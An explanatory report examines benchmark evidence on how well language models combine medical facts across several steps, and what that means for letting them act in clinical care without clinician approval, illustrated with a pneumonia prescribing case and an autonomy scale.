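# Multi-step clinical reasoning by language models: the benchmark evidence, and whether models can be used without supervision

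## What is multi-step clinical reasoning, and what counts as unsupervised use?

Multi-step clinical reasoning means combining several medical facts to reach a decision about a patient. For example, a doctor has to work out which disease is causing a patient's complaint and how severe it is, then find a treatment that the patient can take. No single textbook entry covers all of these steps. Hospitals now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise records, suggest diagnoses and draft orders. Some developers want the models to act without a clinician checking each case. Whether that would be safe depends a good deal on how reliably the models can combine facts, which researchers have built tests to measure.

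*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a survey by Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), describes diagnosis as a cycle. The doctor thinks of diseases that could explain the first findings (abduction), works out what else each disease would cause and which test would tell them apart (deduction), and then weighs the evidence to find the most probable disease (induction). Treatment follows and has its own steps.

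### One case, from complaint to prescription

A 29-year-old woman who is 20 weeks pregnant sees her GP after three days of fever and a cough with green phlegm. The GP hears crackles at the base of her right lung. The patient is alert, breathes 20 times a minute and has a blood pressure of 115/70. Penicillin once made her throat swell so badly that she needed emergency treatment.

The drug choices and doses below come from *Community-acquired pneumonia (adults presenting to primary care)* (2025), a summary for GPs by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for England's health service.

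1. Fever and cough, with crackles over one part of the lung, suggest pneumonia. *Bridge fact: she has pneumonia.*
2. The CRB65 score gives one point each for confusion, a breathing rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A score of 0 points to low-severity disease, and she scores 0. *Bridge fact: her pneumonia is of low severity.*
3. The first-choice antibiotic for low-severity pneumonia is amoxicillin, 500 mg three times a day for five days. *Bridge fact: amoxicillin would be the usual drug.*
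4. Amoxicillin is a penicillin, and she cannot take penicillins. *Bridge fact: she needs an alternative.*
5. The usual alternatives are doxycycline and clarithromycin. *Bridge fact: most patients with her allergy would get one of these two.*
6. In pregnancy the alternative is erythromycin. *Answer: erythromycin, 500 mg four times a day for five days.*

Each move from one fact to the next is a hop. A bridge fact is an unstated fact that connects two others. For example, the woman's story doesn't mention pneumonia or amoxicillin, and neither word has to appear on the prescription, but the reasoning from her story to the prescription depends on both.

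The work is less mechanical than the list makes it look. A blood clot in the lung can also cause fever and a cough, and pregnancy makes clots more likely, so the first line requires a full round of the diagnostic cycle. NICE tells doctors to assess severity using both the CRB65 score and clinical judgement, and a GP might well send a pregnant woman to hospital whatever her score.

A mistake partway through usually leads to a prescription that would be right for a different patient. If the GP overlooks the allergy, the answer is amoxicillin, which could kill her. If the GP overlooks the pregnancy, the answer could be doxycycline, which doctors avoid in pregnancy because it can damage the baby's developing teeth and bones. It could also be clarithromycin, which is a closer call. It is a macrolide, but GPnotebook, an online reference for GPs, lists erythromycin as the preferred macrolide for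 pregnant women. A mistake at the start affects more of the reasoning, because a GP who takes the illness for a viral cold prescribes no antibiotic and never considers the later facts. Researchers call it error propagation when a wrong answer at one step causes wrong answers at the steps that build on it.

### The same knowledge, in pieces or as a chain

An examiner could test what the GP knows one fact at a time:

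- Which antibiotic is the first choice for an adult with low-severity pneumonia?
- To which class of drugs does amoxicillin belong?
- Which antibiotic suits a pregnant woman with pneumonia who is allergic to penicillin?

Each of these is a one-step question because a single stored fact answers it. A multi-step (or multi-hop) question requires combining two or more facts. The shortest kind combines two: "To which class of drugs does the first-choice antibiotic for low-severity pneumonia belong?" The answer is the penicillins, and the bridge fact, amoxicillin, appears in neither the question nor the answer. The longest kind gives the woman's whole case and asks for a prescription.

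The one-step gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on one-step items and its accuracy on multi-step items of the same kind. Having both figures helps because a model can fail a multi-step question in two ways. It may lack one of the facts, or it may answer every one-step question correctly but fail to combine the facts. More medical text in training might fix the first problem without helping the second. The comparison is fair only if both sets of items draw on similar facts, since a multi-step set full of rare diseases would be harder for reasons unrelated to the number of steps.

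A right answer can also mislead, because the candidate may have reached it by a shortcut, meaning a method such as elimination or surface association that skips the intended steps. Suppose the long question offers amoxicillin, doxycycline, clarithromycin and erythromycin as options. The story mentions a penicillin allergy, which rules out amoxicillin, and pregnancy, which rules out doxycycline. The candidate can then pick erythromycin over clarithromycin because "pregnant" and "erythromycin" often appear together in medical writing. This earns full marks without diagnosing pneumonia or judging how severe it is.

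### Models, retrieval and knowledge graphs

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and the medical facts in that writing end up spread across billions of numerical settings, so no one can look up and correct a fact about amoxicillin as they could in a reference book. According to Ren and colleagues, developers may then train the model further for medicine, first on medical papers and patient records, then on worked examples, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

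A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often teach this by having it imitate solutions written by a stronger model, but AlphaMed, a system in the survey by Ren and colleagues, learned medical reasoning from rewards on multiple-choice questions, with no worked solutions to copy. A user can also get an ordinary model to write out steps by asking for them, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

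Retrieval means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The full guideline behind the pneumonia example, NICE's *Pneumonia* (2025), came out on 2 September 2025. A model whose training text stops before that date cannot have learned it, but a retrieval system can supply the relevant page. Even with these facts in its input, the model still has to infer that the allergy on one page rules out the drug on another.

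A knowledge graph is a database of entities, such as drugs, genes and diseases, joined by labelled relations. One entry might link amoxicillin to penicillins with the label "is a", and another might link low-severity pneumonia to amoxicillin with the label "first-line treatment". Combining these two links gives the two-fact question above, along with its answer and its bridge fact. A program can do this many thousands of times, which makes knowledge graphs an easy source of multi-step questions. However, any errors or omissions in the links carry over to the questions. For example, a graph that leaves out pregnancy will produce questions that ignore it as a reason to avoid doxycycline.

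### How researchers score the answers

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure. MedQA, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In a knowledge-chain benchmark, the developers build or label each item according to the chain of medical facts needed to answer it.

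Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to score because a program can compare each chosen letter with the key and report the share that match. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, and ruling out wrong options before guessing raises that average.

Asking for free-text answers removes the options and some of the shortcuts they allow, but someone has to decide what counts as correct. A program can check a bare drug name by looking for a match, but a full plan for the pregnant woman is harder to grade because several good plans exist. Researchers therefore write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. In her case, an answer might gain marks for the right drug, the right dose and advice on when to come back, and lose marks for recommending any penicillin.

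Clinicians can apply the rubric, but this is slow and expensive. A second language model can apply it instead, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". McKinney and colleagues suggest having several models do the same judging and having people review a sample by hand. This safeguard matters because scores from this kind of test can change with the choice of judge, as Ren and colleagues point out.

Whatever the format, a model's score depends on whether it is calculated per question or per case. A benchmark may include several questions about each patient, and a model can answer most of the questions correctly while getting at least one wrong for most patients. Case-level accuracy is stricter because it counts a case as correct only if the model answers every question about the patient correctly.

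McKinney and colleagues also warn that a score can mislead. Test questions may have been in the model's training text, so that the model is partly repeating memorized text. A patient's record may reveal the answer, as when a test of spotting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) includes the antibiotics that doctors had already started. The same model can also give different answers to the same question from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence.

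### Where supervision ends

Use is unsupervised when a model's output takes effect on a patient without a clinician approving that case first. Vendors apply the looser word "autonomous" to very different products, so a scale helps. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes one with five levels. The levels apply to the woman with pneumonia as follows.

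| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supply information | The GP asks which antibiotics the guideline lists, and the system displays them. |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend | The system recommends erythromycin for this patient. The GP decides and writes the prescription. |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action for approval | The system fills in the prescription. Nothing goes to the pharmacy until the GP has read and signed it. |
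| A3, bounded delegated action | Act alone within set limits | The system sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself, because she meets criteria that doctors wrote beforehand. |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Run care over time and adjust it | The system checks on her daily, changes the antibiotic if the fever persists and decides when to stop. |

The level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The same software may be at A0 when it summarises a record and at A3 when it reorders a routine blood test. The level may also change from patient to patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025), for example, proposes that a system act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and only support the clinician on the rest.

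Between A1 and A2, the system starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out. Some products already do this. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, cites a tool from the records company Epic that fills in sets of orders from a patient's data, though a clinician still has to release them.

That requirement applies at A2 but no longer at A3. Whether a model can be trusted on its own becomes a question at this boundary, because below it a clinician has a chance to catch faulty reasoning before it reaches the patient. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its critical transition at the same place, where a system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, prescription-refill pilots in that state would cross this boundary in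 their second phase, when refills may go straight to the pharmacist. A4 is further off, because *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, found no current system that fully runs a clinical workflow from end to end.

A signature is not enough to keep a system at A2. Liu and Liu require authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case, and a draft Utah law of November 2026 shows how easily an approval can fall short of that. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post on the draft, lists five practices that would not count as meaningful review:

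- spot checks, in which a clinician reads some outputs and skips others;
- review that comes once the patient has already received the output;
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
- a default of going ahead, which the clinician has to step in to prevent;
- review by someone whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of each output.

A hospital can drift into the last of these without changing any software. For example, a GP who signs two hundred prepared prescriptions in an hour is officially working at A2, but in practice this is close to A3.

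The definition leaves out a common situation, in which someone describes a cough to a chatbot and stays at home because of the reply. That person may come to harm without any clinician having seen the exchange. But the system supplied information and took no clinical action, so it falls below the boundary on Liu and Liu's scale.

### What trust means

Here, trusting a system means knowing how often it makes errors on a stated task and how serious they are, and finding that acceptable. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly proposes widening a system's permissions only as evidence of safe behaviour accumulates.

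The definition has to include the task because a model's record on refills is weak evidence of how well it makes new diagnoses. It also has to include severity because a plain error rate treats all mistakes alike. Clarithromycin and amoxicillin would both count as wrong answers for the woman with pneumonia, but clarithromycin would probably do her little harm, while amoxicillin could close her throat. Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, a condition appears in 5% of patients' notes, so a model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

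There is no agreed standard for how low the rate must be. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reported a talk by Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body. Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody yet knows.

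## How much accuracy is lost when a question needs two facts instead of one?

Any model that makes mistakes on single facts will make more of them on questions that need two. Suppose a model answers 90% of one-step drug questions correctly, and its mistakes on different facts are unrelated. It should then score about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, on questions that join two of those facts, even if it always combines them correctly. In general, a one-step accuracy of p gives an expected two-step accuracy of p². A drop in accuracy from one-step to two-step questions is evidence of trouble combining facts only when the two-step score is clearly below p². The score can also be above p², because a model that knows one fact about a disease often knows the next one too, and because a model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer without knowing both facts.

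Some well-known multi-hop benchmarks have no matching one-step items at all, so their scores cannot measure the gap, however low or high they are.

### BioHopR: paired questions from a knowledge graph

BioHopR, a 2025 benchmark, comes closest to a matched design. It consists of linked pairs of one-hop and two-hop questions, built from chains of facts in PrimeKG, a large public knowledge graph of diseases, drugs and genes. *SSE-Bio* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports about 7,630 pairs. Many questions have several right answers, since a disease may have several drugs and a drug may act on several proteins.

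In an invented example, the one-hop question is "Name a protein that allopurinol acts on", and the two-hop question is "Name a protein that a gout drug acts on". The second question leaves out the name of the drug, which is the bridge fact. Allopurinol acts on the enzyme xanthine oxidase, and colchicine, another gout drug, acts on tubulin, so either protein would be a correct answer to the second question.

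OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, had a precision of 37.93% on the one-hop questions and 14.57% on the two-hop questions, and did better than GPT-4o, the company's main model in 2024. Precision here means the share of a model's answers that match an answer in the graph. O3-mini lost more than half of its correct answers when the bridge fact disappeared from the question, which sounds like a failure to combine facts. But the square of 37.93% is 14.4%, so its two-hop score is almost exactly what two unrelated lookups would predict. (The comparison is rough. Two-hop questions tend to have more acceptable answers, which makes a lucky hit likelier.)

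The one-hop score is the odder result. A model that answers only 38% of single-fact questions correctly either lacks a lot of pharmacological knowledge or loses marks for other reasons. Some of the losses are probably due to gaps in PrimeKG, because a model gets no credit for a true answer that is missing from the graph.

The result is also old by now, and newer results on BioHopR are not always comparable with it. *SSE-Bio*, for instance, describes an agent trained on 70% of the pairs and tested on the other 30%, about 2,290 pairs. By training on thousands of questions from the same graph, a system learns which relations come up and how PrimeKG names things, and o3-mini had no such training. A fair update would run a current model on both halves of each pair without training it on BioHopR.

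Other benchmarks test longer chains. *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning* (2026) introduces BioMedHop, a set of 10,045 questions, 42.0% of which require either following a four-hop path or counting a set of answers. In some questions, the model must find the disease connected to several clues, such as a gene, a symptom and a compound. In others, it must follow a path from a body part through a gene and an unnamed disease to a compound. Under the same assumption that mistakes are unrelated, a model that gets 90% of single facts right would get about 66% of four-hop paths right.

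### MedHopQA: two Wikipedia articles and a typed answer

MedHopQA is a set of 1,000 questions that researchers at the US National Library of Medicine and its parent institutes prepared for a competition at the BioCreative IX workshop in 2025. Each question combines facts from two linked Wikipedia articles, and most are about rare diseases. Contestants' systems had to answer in at most three words.

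An invented question in this style is "On which chromosome is the gene that causes Wilson disease?" The article on the disease gives the gene, ATP7B, and the article on the gene gives chromosome 13. The model has no answer options to eliminate. *MedHopQA* (2026), the paper on the finished benchmark, reports that the organisers guard against memorised answers by mixing the 1,000 scored questions into a public set of 10,000 and withholding the answers.

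*Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025) reports 48 official entries from 13 teams. The zero-shot baseline, a language model answering without worked examples or retrieval, scored 60.2% on exact match, which requires a short answer to agree with the key almost word for word. The best result was 87.3%. On a looser score that credits the right medical concept whatever its wording, the baseline reached 67.4% and the best result was 89.3%. The gap is 27 points on exact match but 22 on the looser score, so part of the improvement came from phrasing answers the way the key does.

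Under exact match, a system that answered the Wilson question with "13q14.3" might get no marks, even though that is the gene's precise position on chromosome 13. Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues (2026), in *MedHopper*, report that their own system's persistent errors included confusing a chromosome with a position on it and answering "yes" or "no" where the key had a symptom. MedHopper runs on a single consumer graphics card and scored 55%, below the organisers' baseline, even though it could search a collection of Wikipedia health articles and the baseline could not. The small models that fit on such a card probably account for much of the difference.

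The winning team, Jung, Hwang and colleagues, has since published its own analysis in *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA* (2026). They first tested GPT-4o without any documents on 45 practice questions. It got 27 right, or 60%, almost the same as the official baseline. Their competition system, which combined several search methods, scored 84% by their own count. This is lower than the official 87.3%, probably because they did not have the organisers' list of accepted synonyms.

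Jung and colleagues later repeated the test with newer models. GPT-4o had scored 78% with one search method. With the same method, GPT-5.2 scored 78% to 80%, depending on its settings, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87%. The full system, rebuilt with both newer models, also reached 87%. All of these systems had documents to consult, so the results don't show how well the newer models would do from memory.

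It is also unclear how many of the questions need more than one step. *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second, which splits some questions into a series of smaller ones but answers others directly. MedHopper sorts its questions similarly. A question written from two articles may take only one step if a system finds both facts on one page.

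MedHopQA has no matched set of one-article questions, so the 60.2% score is hard to interpret. A model could score about the same if it recalled 78% of the single facts and combined them perfectly (0.78 × 0.78 is 0.61), or if it recalled nearly all of them but often failed to combine them.

### How ShatterMed-QA tries to block shortcuts

In *Shattering the Shortcut*, Zi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to build a multiple-choice test that models could not pass by skipping steps. The test, ShatterMed-QA, has 10,558 questions in English and Chinese, and 78% of them concern diagnosis. The developers use diabetes to illustrate how they made the questions.

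1. **Build a graph.** A program divides medical texts into passages and extracts links between entities, such as diseases and mechanisms.
2. **Prune the hubs.** A hub is a node with links to almost everything, such as "blood" or "inflammation". In the unpruned graph, diabetes connects to bone fracture in two hops through "blood", which explains nothing. The program removes every entity that appears more than 50 times, plus a list of generic terms such as "patient". The shortest remaining route has four hops: diabetes causes certain sugar-damaged proteins to build up, these suppress the cells that make bone, bone quality falls, and the bone breaks.
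3. **Hide the bridge fact.** The program picks a two-hop chain from A through a bridge to B. A language model writes a patient's story based on A and asks about B, without using the name of the bridge. Here the bridge is the build-up of damaged proteins, and B is the effect on bone-making cells.
4. **Add a sibling distractor.** The program looks for a close relative of the bridge in the graph and takes that relative's consequence as a wrong option. Sorbitol, a sugar alcohol, also builds up in diabetes, but it damages nerve-supporting cells. Both options are real complications of diabetes, so knowing that the patient has diabetes doesn't settle the question.

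The last two steps address weaknesses of multiple-choice tests. A question that named the bridge would require only one hop, and a candidate could easily eliminate wrong options that had nothing to do with the disease.

The pruning is less convincing. Zi and colleagues prove that removing nodes from any graph can never shorten the shortest route between two others, but this doesn't show that the routes got longer. The average shortest route grew by only 1% to 2%, from 3.549 to 3.603 hops in the Chinese graph and from 2.772 to 2.802 in the English one. A deeper problem is that a model answering from memory doesn't use this graph, so deleting "blood" from it doesn't remove any association with blood that the model learned in training.

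### What the two measures count

Accuracy alone cannot show why a model failed, so Zi and colleagues define two further measures. The first concerns which wrong option the model chose:

*Hard-negative error rate = wrong answers that chose the sibling distractor ÷ all wrong answers*

On a four-option question, a model that picked at random among the three wrong answers would have a rate of about 33%. Zi and colleagues treat a rate well above this as proof that the model bypassed the bridge fact.

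The other measure compares the model's answers with and without help:

*Recovery rate = questions wrong from memory but right with documents ÷ all questions wrong from memory*

For the second attempt, the developers place the passage containing the bridge fact among other retrieved documents. They interpret a high recovery rate as a sign that the model could reason once it had the missing fact.

Neither inference is safe. The sibling distractor is meant to be the most tempting wrong option, so someone who reasons carefully and slips at the last step would tend to choose it too. This happened in a published example about a 25-year-old man with a lifelong productive cough, recurrent sinusitis, reduced fertility and a heart on the right side of his chest. The question asks which bacterium most often causes pneumonia in such a patient after a viral infection. The bridge fact is Kartagener syndrome,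 an inherited disorder in which the airways cannot clear mucus. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, identified the syndrome in its written reasoning but chose *Staphylococcus aureus* instead of the keyed answer, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Zi and colleagues class this as a shortcut, but the model had found the bridge fact and got the next fact wrong.

Another example fits the description of a shortcut much better. A woman with fibroids receives an injection that provides "continuous stimulation" of the pituitary gland, and the question is about the levels of two hormones eight weeks later. Continuous stimulation first raises both hormones and then suppresses them, so the correct answer is that both are low. Gemma-2-9b, a small open model from Google, went straight from "stimulation" to high levels of both, matching a word in the question to a word in an option without using the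 intermediate fact.

The recovery rate counts questions that a model gets wrong from memory but right when given the passage the question came from, so the model may simply be finding the keyed answer there. The measure also ignores questions that the model got right from memory but wrong after seeing the documents. In an example about anaesthetics during neck surgery, 17 of 21 models answered wrongly from memory, and 16 of those 17 answered correctly with the passage. Yet the paper also cites an anaesthesia case, apparently the same one, as an example of a treatment question that may have no single right answer. A model that changes its answer there may have had no gap in its reasoning and simply learned which drug the textbook recommends.

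### Do models "severely struggle"?

Zi and colleagues tested 21 language models, which answered from memory, on questions divided into easy and hard. They write in their abstract that language models "severely struggle" with multi-hop diagnostic reasoning, but selected scores for the stronger models do not fit that description.

| Model | English easy | English hard | Chinese easy | Chinese hard |
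|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.45 | 96.81 | 97.82 | 96.33 |
| Grok-4-fast-reasoning | 98.18 | 97.87 | 98.59 | 96.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 96.25 | 93.85 | 92.35 | 84.71 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.04 | 86.47 | 95.11 | 92.35 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 77.17 | 55.82 | 77.79 | 79.51 |
| BioMistral-7B | 60.59 | 54.64 | 52.17 | 44.04 |

GPT-5-mini, which was not OpenAI's largest model when it came out in 2025, lost only 0.64 points between the easy and hard English questions. Models small enough to run on a single graphics card had more difficulty. BioMistral, a small model with extra medical training, got fewer than half of the hard Chinese questions right. The pattern is uneven even among small models: Gemma-2-9b dropped 21 points in English but did slightly better on the hard questions than on the easy ones in Chinese. One version of Grok 4.1 scored 74.35% on the easy English questions and 96.10% on the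 hard ones, which looks more like a technical fault in the easy run than a fact about reasoning.

The abstract reports a hard-negative error rate of 53%, against 33% for random choice. This rate is the share of a model's errors in which it chose the sibling distractor, the wrong answer intended as a trap. The 53% is for GPT-5-mini, which made 66 errors on the 2,019 hard questions in both languages. It chose the sibling distractor in 35 of those errors, which is 1.7% of the questions. BioMistral's rate is lower, at 26%, but it made 951 errors and chose the sibling distractor in 243 of them, about seven times as often as GPT-5-mini. The rate is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is because it divides by the number of errors, so a strong model with a few errors can look worse than a weak one with hundreds.

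With so few errors, chance matters as well. The paper covers eight proprietary models, and for six of them the rate is close enough to 33% that random choice among the wrong options could have produced it. Only GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano stand out. (Two models chose an option E in the neck-surgery example, so some questions may have five options. Random choice would then give 25%, and more of the rates would stand out.)

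### When a model agrees with a wrong answer key

High scores on ShatterMed-QA are also hard to interpret because physicians found flaws in some of its questions. Three physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed 700 questions, and the paper gives detailed results for the 327 hard Chinese ones. They judged 21 of these incorrect. Another nine followed textbook logic that conflicts with newer guidelines, and 33 were ambiguous because more than one option could be justified. The remaining 264 (80.7%) were sound.

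GPT-5-mini scored 96.33% on the same 327 questions, so it disagreed with the answer key on 12. Even if all 12 were among the 21 incorrect items, the model gave the keyed answer on the other nine. If "incorrect" means that the keyed answer is wrong, GPT-5-mini was marked correct for at least nine answers that physicians consider wrong.

A doctor who answered every question correctly would have disagreed with the key on all 21 incorrect items and scored at most 306 out of 327, or 93.6%. GPT-5-mini scored 96.3%, so its score must partly reflect agreement with the process that produced the questions rather than correct medical answers. That score implies an error rate of 3.7%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 10.1% (9 to 33 wrong answers), depending on how many of its 12 disagreements with the key fall on the 21 incorrect items.

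A model could share the answer key's mistakes for a few reasons. It may have learned from the same textbooks, including their outdated passages. The wording and the options may also reveal which answer the question-writer had in mind. And because a language model wrote the questions, a second language model with similar training may make the same wrong inference.

Zi and colleagues also had three language models rate every question for medical validity. The hard Chinese questions averaged 4.73 out of 5, even though the physicians flagged almost a fifth of them. The raters came from the GPT and Grok families, which also include the top scorers on the test. If these models share some of the answer key's errors, they would be poor at spotting those errors when rating questions and would gain marks from them when taking the test.

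The questions that the physicians judged incorrect don't support the claim that models struggle, because nearly all of GPT-5-mini's correct answers must be on other questions. But this answer key can't measure the last few percentage points of accuracy, which would matter most for unsupervised use.

### Are the easy questions really one-step?

The easy questions in ShatterMed-QA appear to need two facts, so the drop in accuracy from easy to hard probably doesn't measure the effect of adding a second fact. The published procedure builds every question from a two-hop chain with a hidden bridge, and the title and abstract describe the whole set as multi-hop. Zi and colleagues never define "easy" and "hard".

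The published data on the two groups suggest a modest difference. The hard English questions are longer, at about 200 words against 156 for the easy ones, and their wrong options resemble the right one slightly more. The model raters gave both English groups the same average difficulty, 3.11 out of 5. The paper mentions hiding the bridge fact as an example of what makes some questions harder, which would imply that some easy questions leave it visible, but that conflicts with the procedure.

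The easy and hard questions come from the same pruned graph, so the drop in accuracy between them cannot show what pruning does, although Zi and colleagues take it as evidence that pruning works. Testing the effect of pruning would require a second set of questions from the unpruned graph. Both groups also consist of two-hop questions, so the near-zero drop for GPT-5-mini means that it finds them about equally easy, not that it is as accurate with two facts as with one.

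### One-step and multi-step queries on the same graphs

For *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026) wrote 150 queries over five knowledge graphs about drugs, genes, brain regions and mental functions. Fifty need one step (a single hop), 70 need several, and 30 are broader reasoning tasks. A multi-hop query might go from a mental process to the brain regions behind it and then to the drugs that affect them. Such questions are more typical of research than of clinical practice.

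Five models each answered under two conditions, from memory and by translating the question into a formal database query, which a program then ran on the graph. The table gives exact-match accuracy from memory, in per cent, with p² for comparison.

| Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Loss in points | Expected from p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92 | 80 | 12 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 88 | 68 | 20 | 77 |
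| Llama 3 | 85 | 55 | 30 | 72 |
| Qwen | 83 | 54 | 29 | 69 |
| BioGPT | 78 | 40 | 38 | 61 |

GPT-5.1's shortfall against p² is small enough that it could be due to chance, since there were only 70 multi-hop queries. Some of those queries may also need three hops, for which the expected score would be about 78%. The weaker models fall well below p². BioGPT, an older model trained on medical papers, would be expected to score about 47% even if every query needed three hops, but it scored 40% on the actual mixture. Missing facts alone don't easily explain that, so the weaker models probably also have trouble combining the facts they know.

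With the database, GPT-5.1 improved to 95% on single-hop and 88% on multi-hop queries, which cuts its loss to 7 points. This condition tests a different skill, because the database joins the facts and the model only has to describe the right path. Llama 3 stayed at 55% on multi-hop queries. Of the database queries it wrote, 87% could run but only 72% returned the same result as the reference query, since a valid query can still follow the wrong path.

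With only 50 single-hop queries, each is worth two percentage points, so a score of 95% would mean 47.5 correct answers. The figures may be averages over several runs, though Sarabadani and colleagues do not say so. A 5-point difference between two models is too small to rely on here, but a 25-point difference is large enough.

### Stronger models and typed answers

Stronger models tend to lose fewer points. From memory, the loss in the graph-query study ranges from 12 points for GPT-5.1 to 38 for BioGPT, and the models rank in the same order on single-hop and multi-hop queries. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so the best current models may well lose less.

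The loss looks worse when measured by error rate instead of percentage points. GPT-5.1 was wrong on 8% of single-hop queries and 20% of multi-hop ones, 2.5 times as many. For the other four models, the multiple is between 2.7 and 3. The strongest model has a smaller gap mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on single facts, but each extra fact still multiplies them. If that pattern held, a model with a 1% error rate on single-hop queries would be wrong on 2% or 3% of multi-hop ones. This is a guess, because 50 single-hop queries are too few to measure a 1% error rate.

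The answer format seems to matter at least as much as the model. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, scored about 97% on the hard two-hop questions in ShatterMed-QA, where it could choose from a list of answers. Without a list, GPT-4o, its larger predecessor, scored 60% on the MedHopQA practice questions, and o3-mini scored under 15% on two-hop BioHopR. A list lets a model eliminate options and work backwards from each one to see which fits the story. It also removes differences in wording, which lowered the MedHopQA baseline's score by about seven points.

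However, these tests differ in more than format. MedHopQA concentrates on rare diseases, and BioHopR penalises true answers that are missing from its graph. Giving the same model the same questions with and without options would separate the effect of format from that of content. The 264 hard Chinese questions that passed the physicians' review would be a good place to start, because their answers are sound and GPT-5-mini gets at least 252 of them right with the options shown.

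## Do medical exam questions show the same gap?

Medical exam questions show the same gap, but it is smaller and harder to interpret because the exams weren't designed to measure it. A licensing exam mixes questions that need one fact with questions that need several, and the total score combines the results from both.

*Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each kind. To answer one question, a candidate only has to recall that selenium is the element that causes blind staggers, a disease of livestock. Another question describes a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils have shrunk. To choose a treatment, the candidate has to suspect pesticide poisoning, work out what the poison is doing to his nerves, and know that atropine counteracts it.

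Suppose a third of an exam's questions are like the mechanic's and the rest test a single fact. A model that gets 99% of the single-fact questions and 85% of the others right would score about 94% overall, close to what the best models now score on MedQA. A model that gets 94% of both kinds right would score about the same, so the overall score doesn't show whether a model does worse on questions like the mechanic's.

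### How many exam questions need several steps?

Thapa and colleagues used a classifier to sort the questions in 11 medical benchmarks, including MedQA, by whether they test reasoning or knowledge. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for medical text, on most of MedXpertQA, a 2025 set of specialist-level questions already labelled as reasoning (1,861) or knowledge (589). They held back 100 questions, half of each kind, and the classifier labelled 81 of them correctly. Medically trained members of the team matched the official labels on 79%, so the classifier did about as well as they did.

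This method classifies 32.8% of the questions as needing multi-step reasoning, but the figure is less precise than the decimal suggests. When experts checked 100 questions from outside MedXpertQA, 50 with each label, they agreed with 85% of the classifier's labels. If the classifier is wrong equally often for both labels, the true share is about 38%. The team's definition of reasoning also doesn't depend only on the number of steps. It includes any question that calls for diagnostic judgement, and a specialist may recognise some of those diagnoses immediately.

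The table gives selected results in per cent. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the last two listed are small medical models with eight billion parameters.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Loss in points | All questions | All, after a misleading opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 8.1 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 11.0 | 71.7 | 68.0 |
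| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 14.5 | 68.2 | 63.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 12.1 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| MedReason | 54.9 | 41.2 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 24.4 |

The gap is smaller on medical exam questions than in the graph-query study by Sarabadani and colleagues, where errors were 2.5 to 3 times as common on multi-hop queries. The error rate of o4-mini rises by about a third, from 23.0% on knowledge questions to 31.1% on reasoning questions. All five models also score higher on reasoning questions than the square of their knowledge accuracy (59% for o4-mini), which is the score expected if each question required two independent facts. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the models have trouble combining facts, although the answer options raise scores and could hide such trouble.

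Sorting mistakes also make the gap look smaller, because they put some easy questions in the hard group and some hard ones in the easy group. If 15% of each group belongs in the other, o4-mini's real loss is closer to 12 points than to 8.

### A wrong first thought

The last column of the table comes from a test of whether a model can abandon a wrong initial answer, much as a doctor may have to abandon a mistaken first impression. Thapa and colleagues wrote the first sentence of the model's answer, which proposed a wrong option and expressed both doubt and an intention to think more. They averaged the results over three versions with different wrong options.

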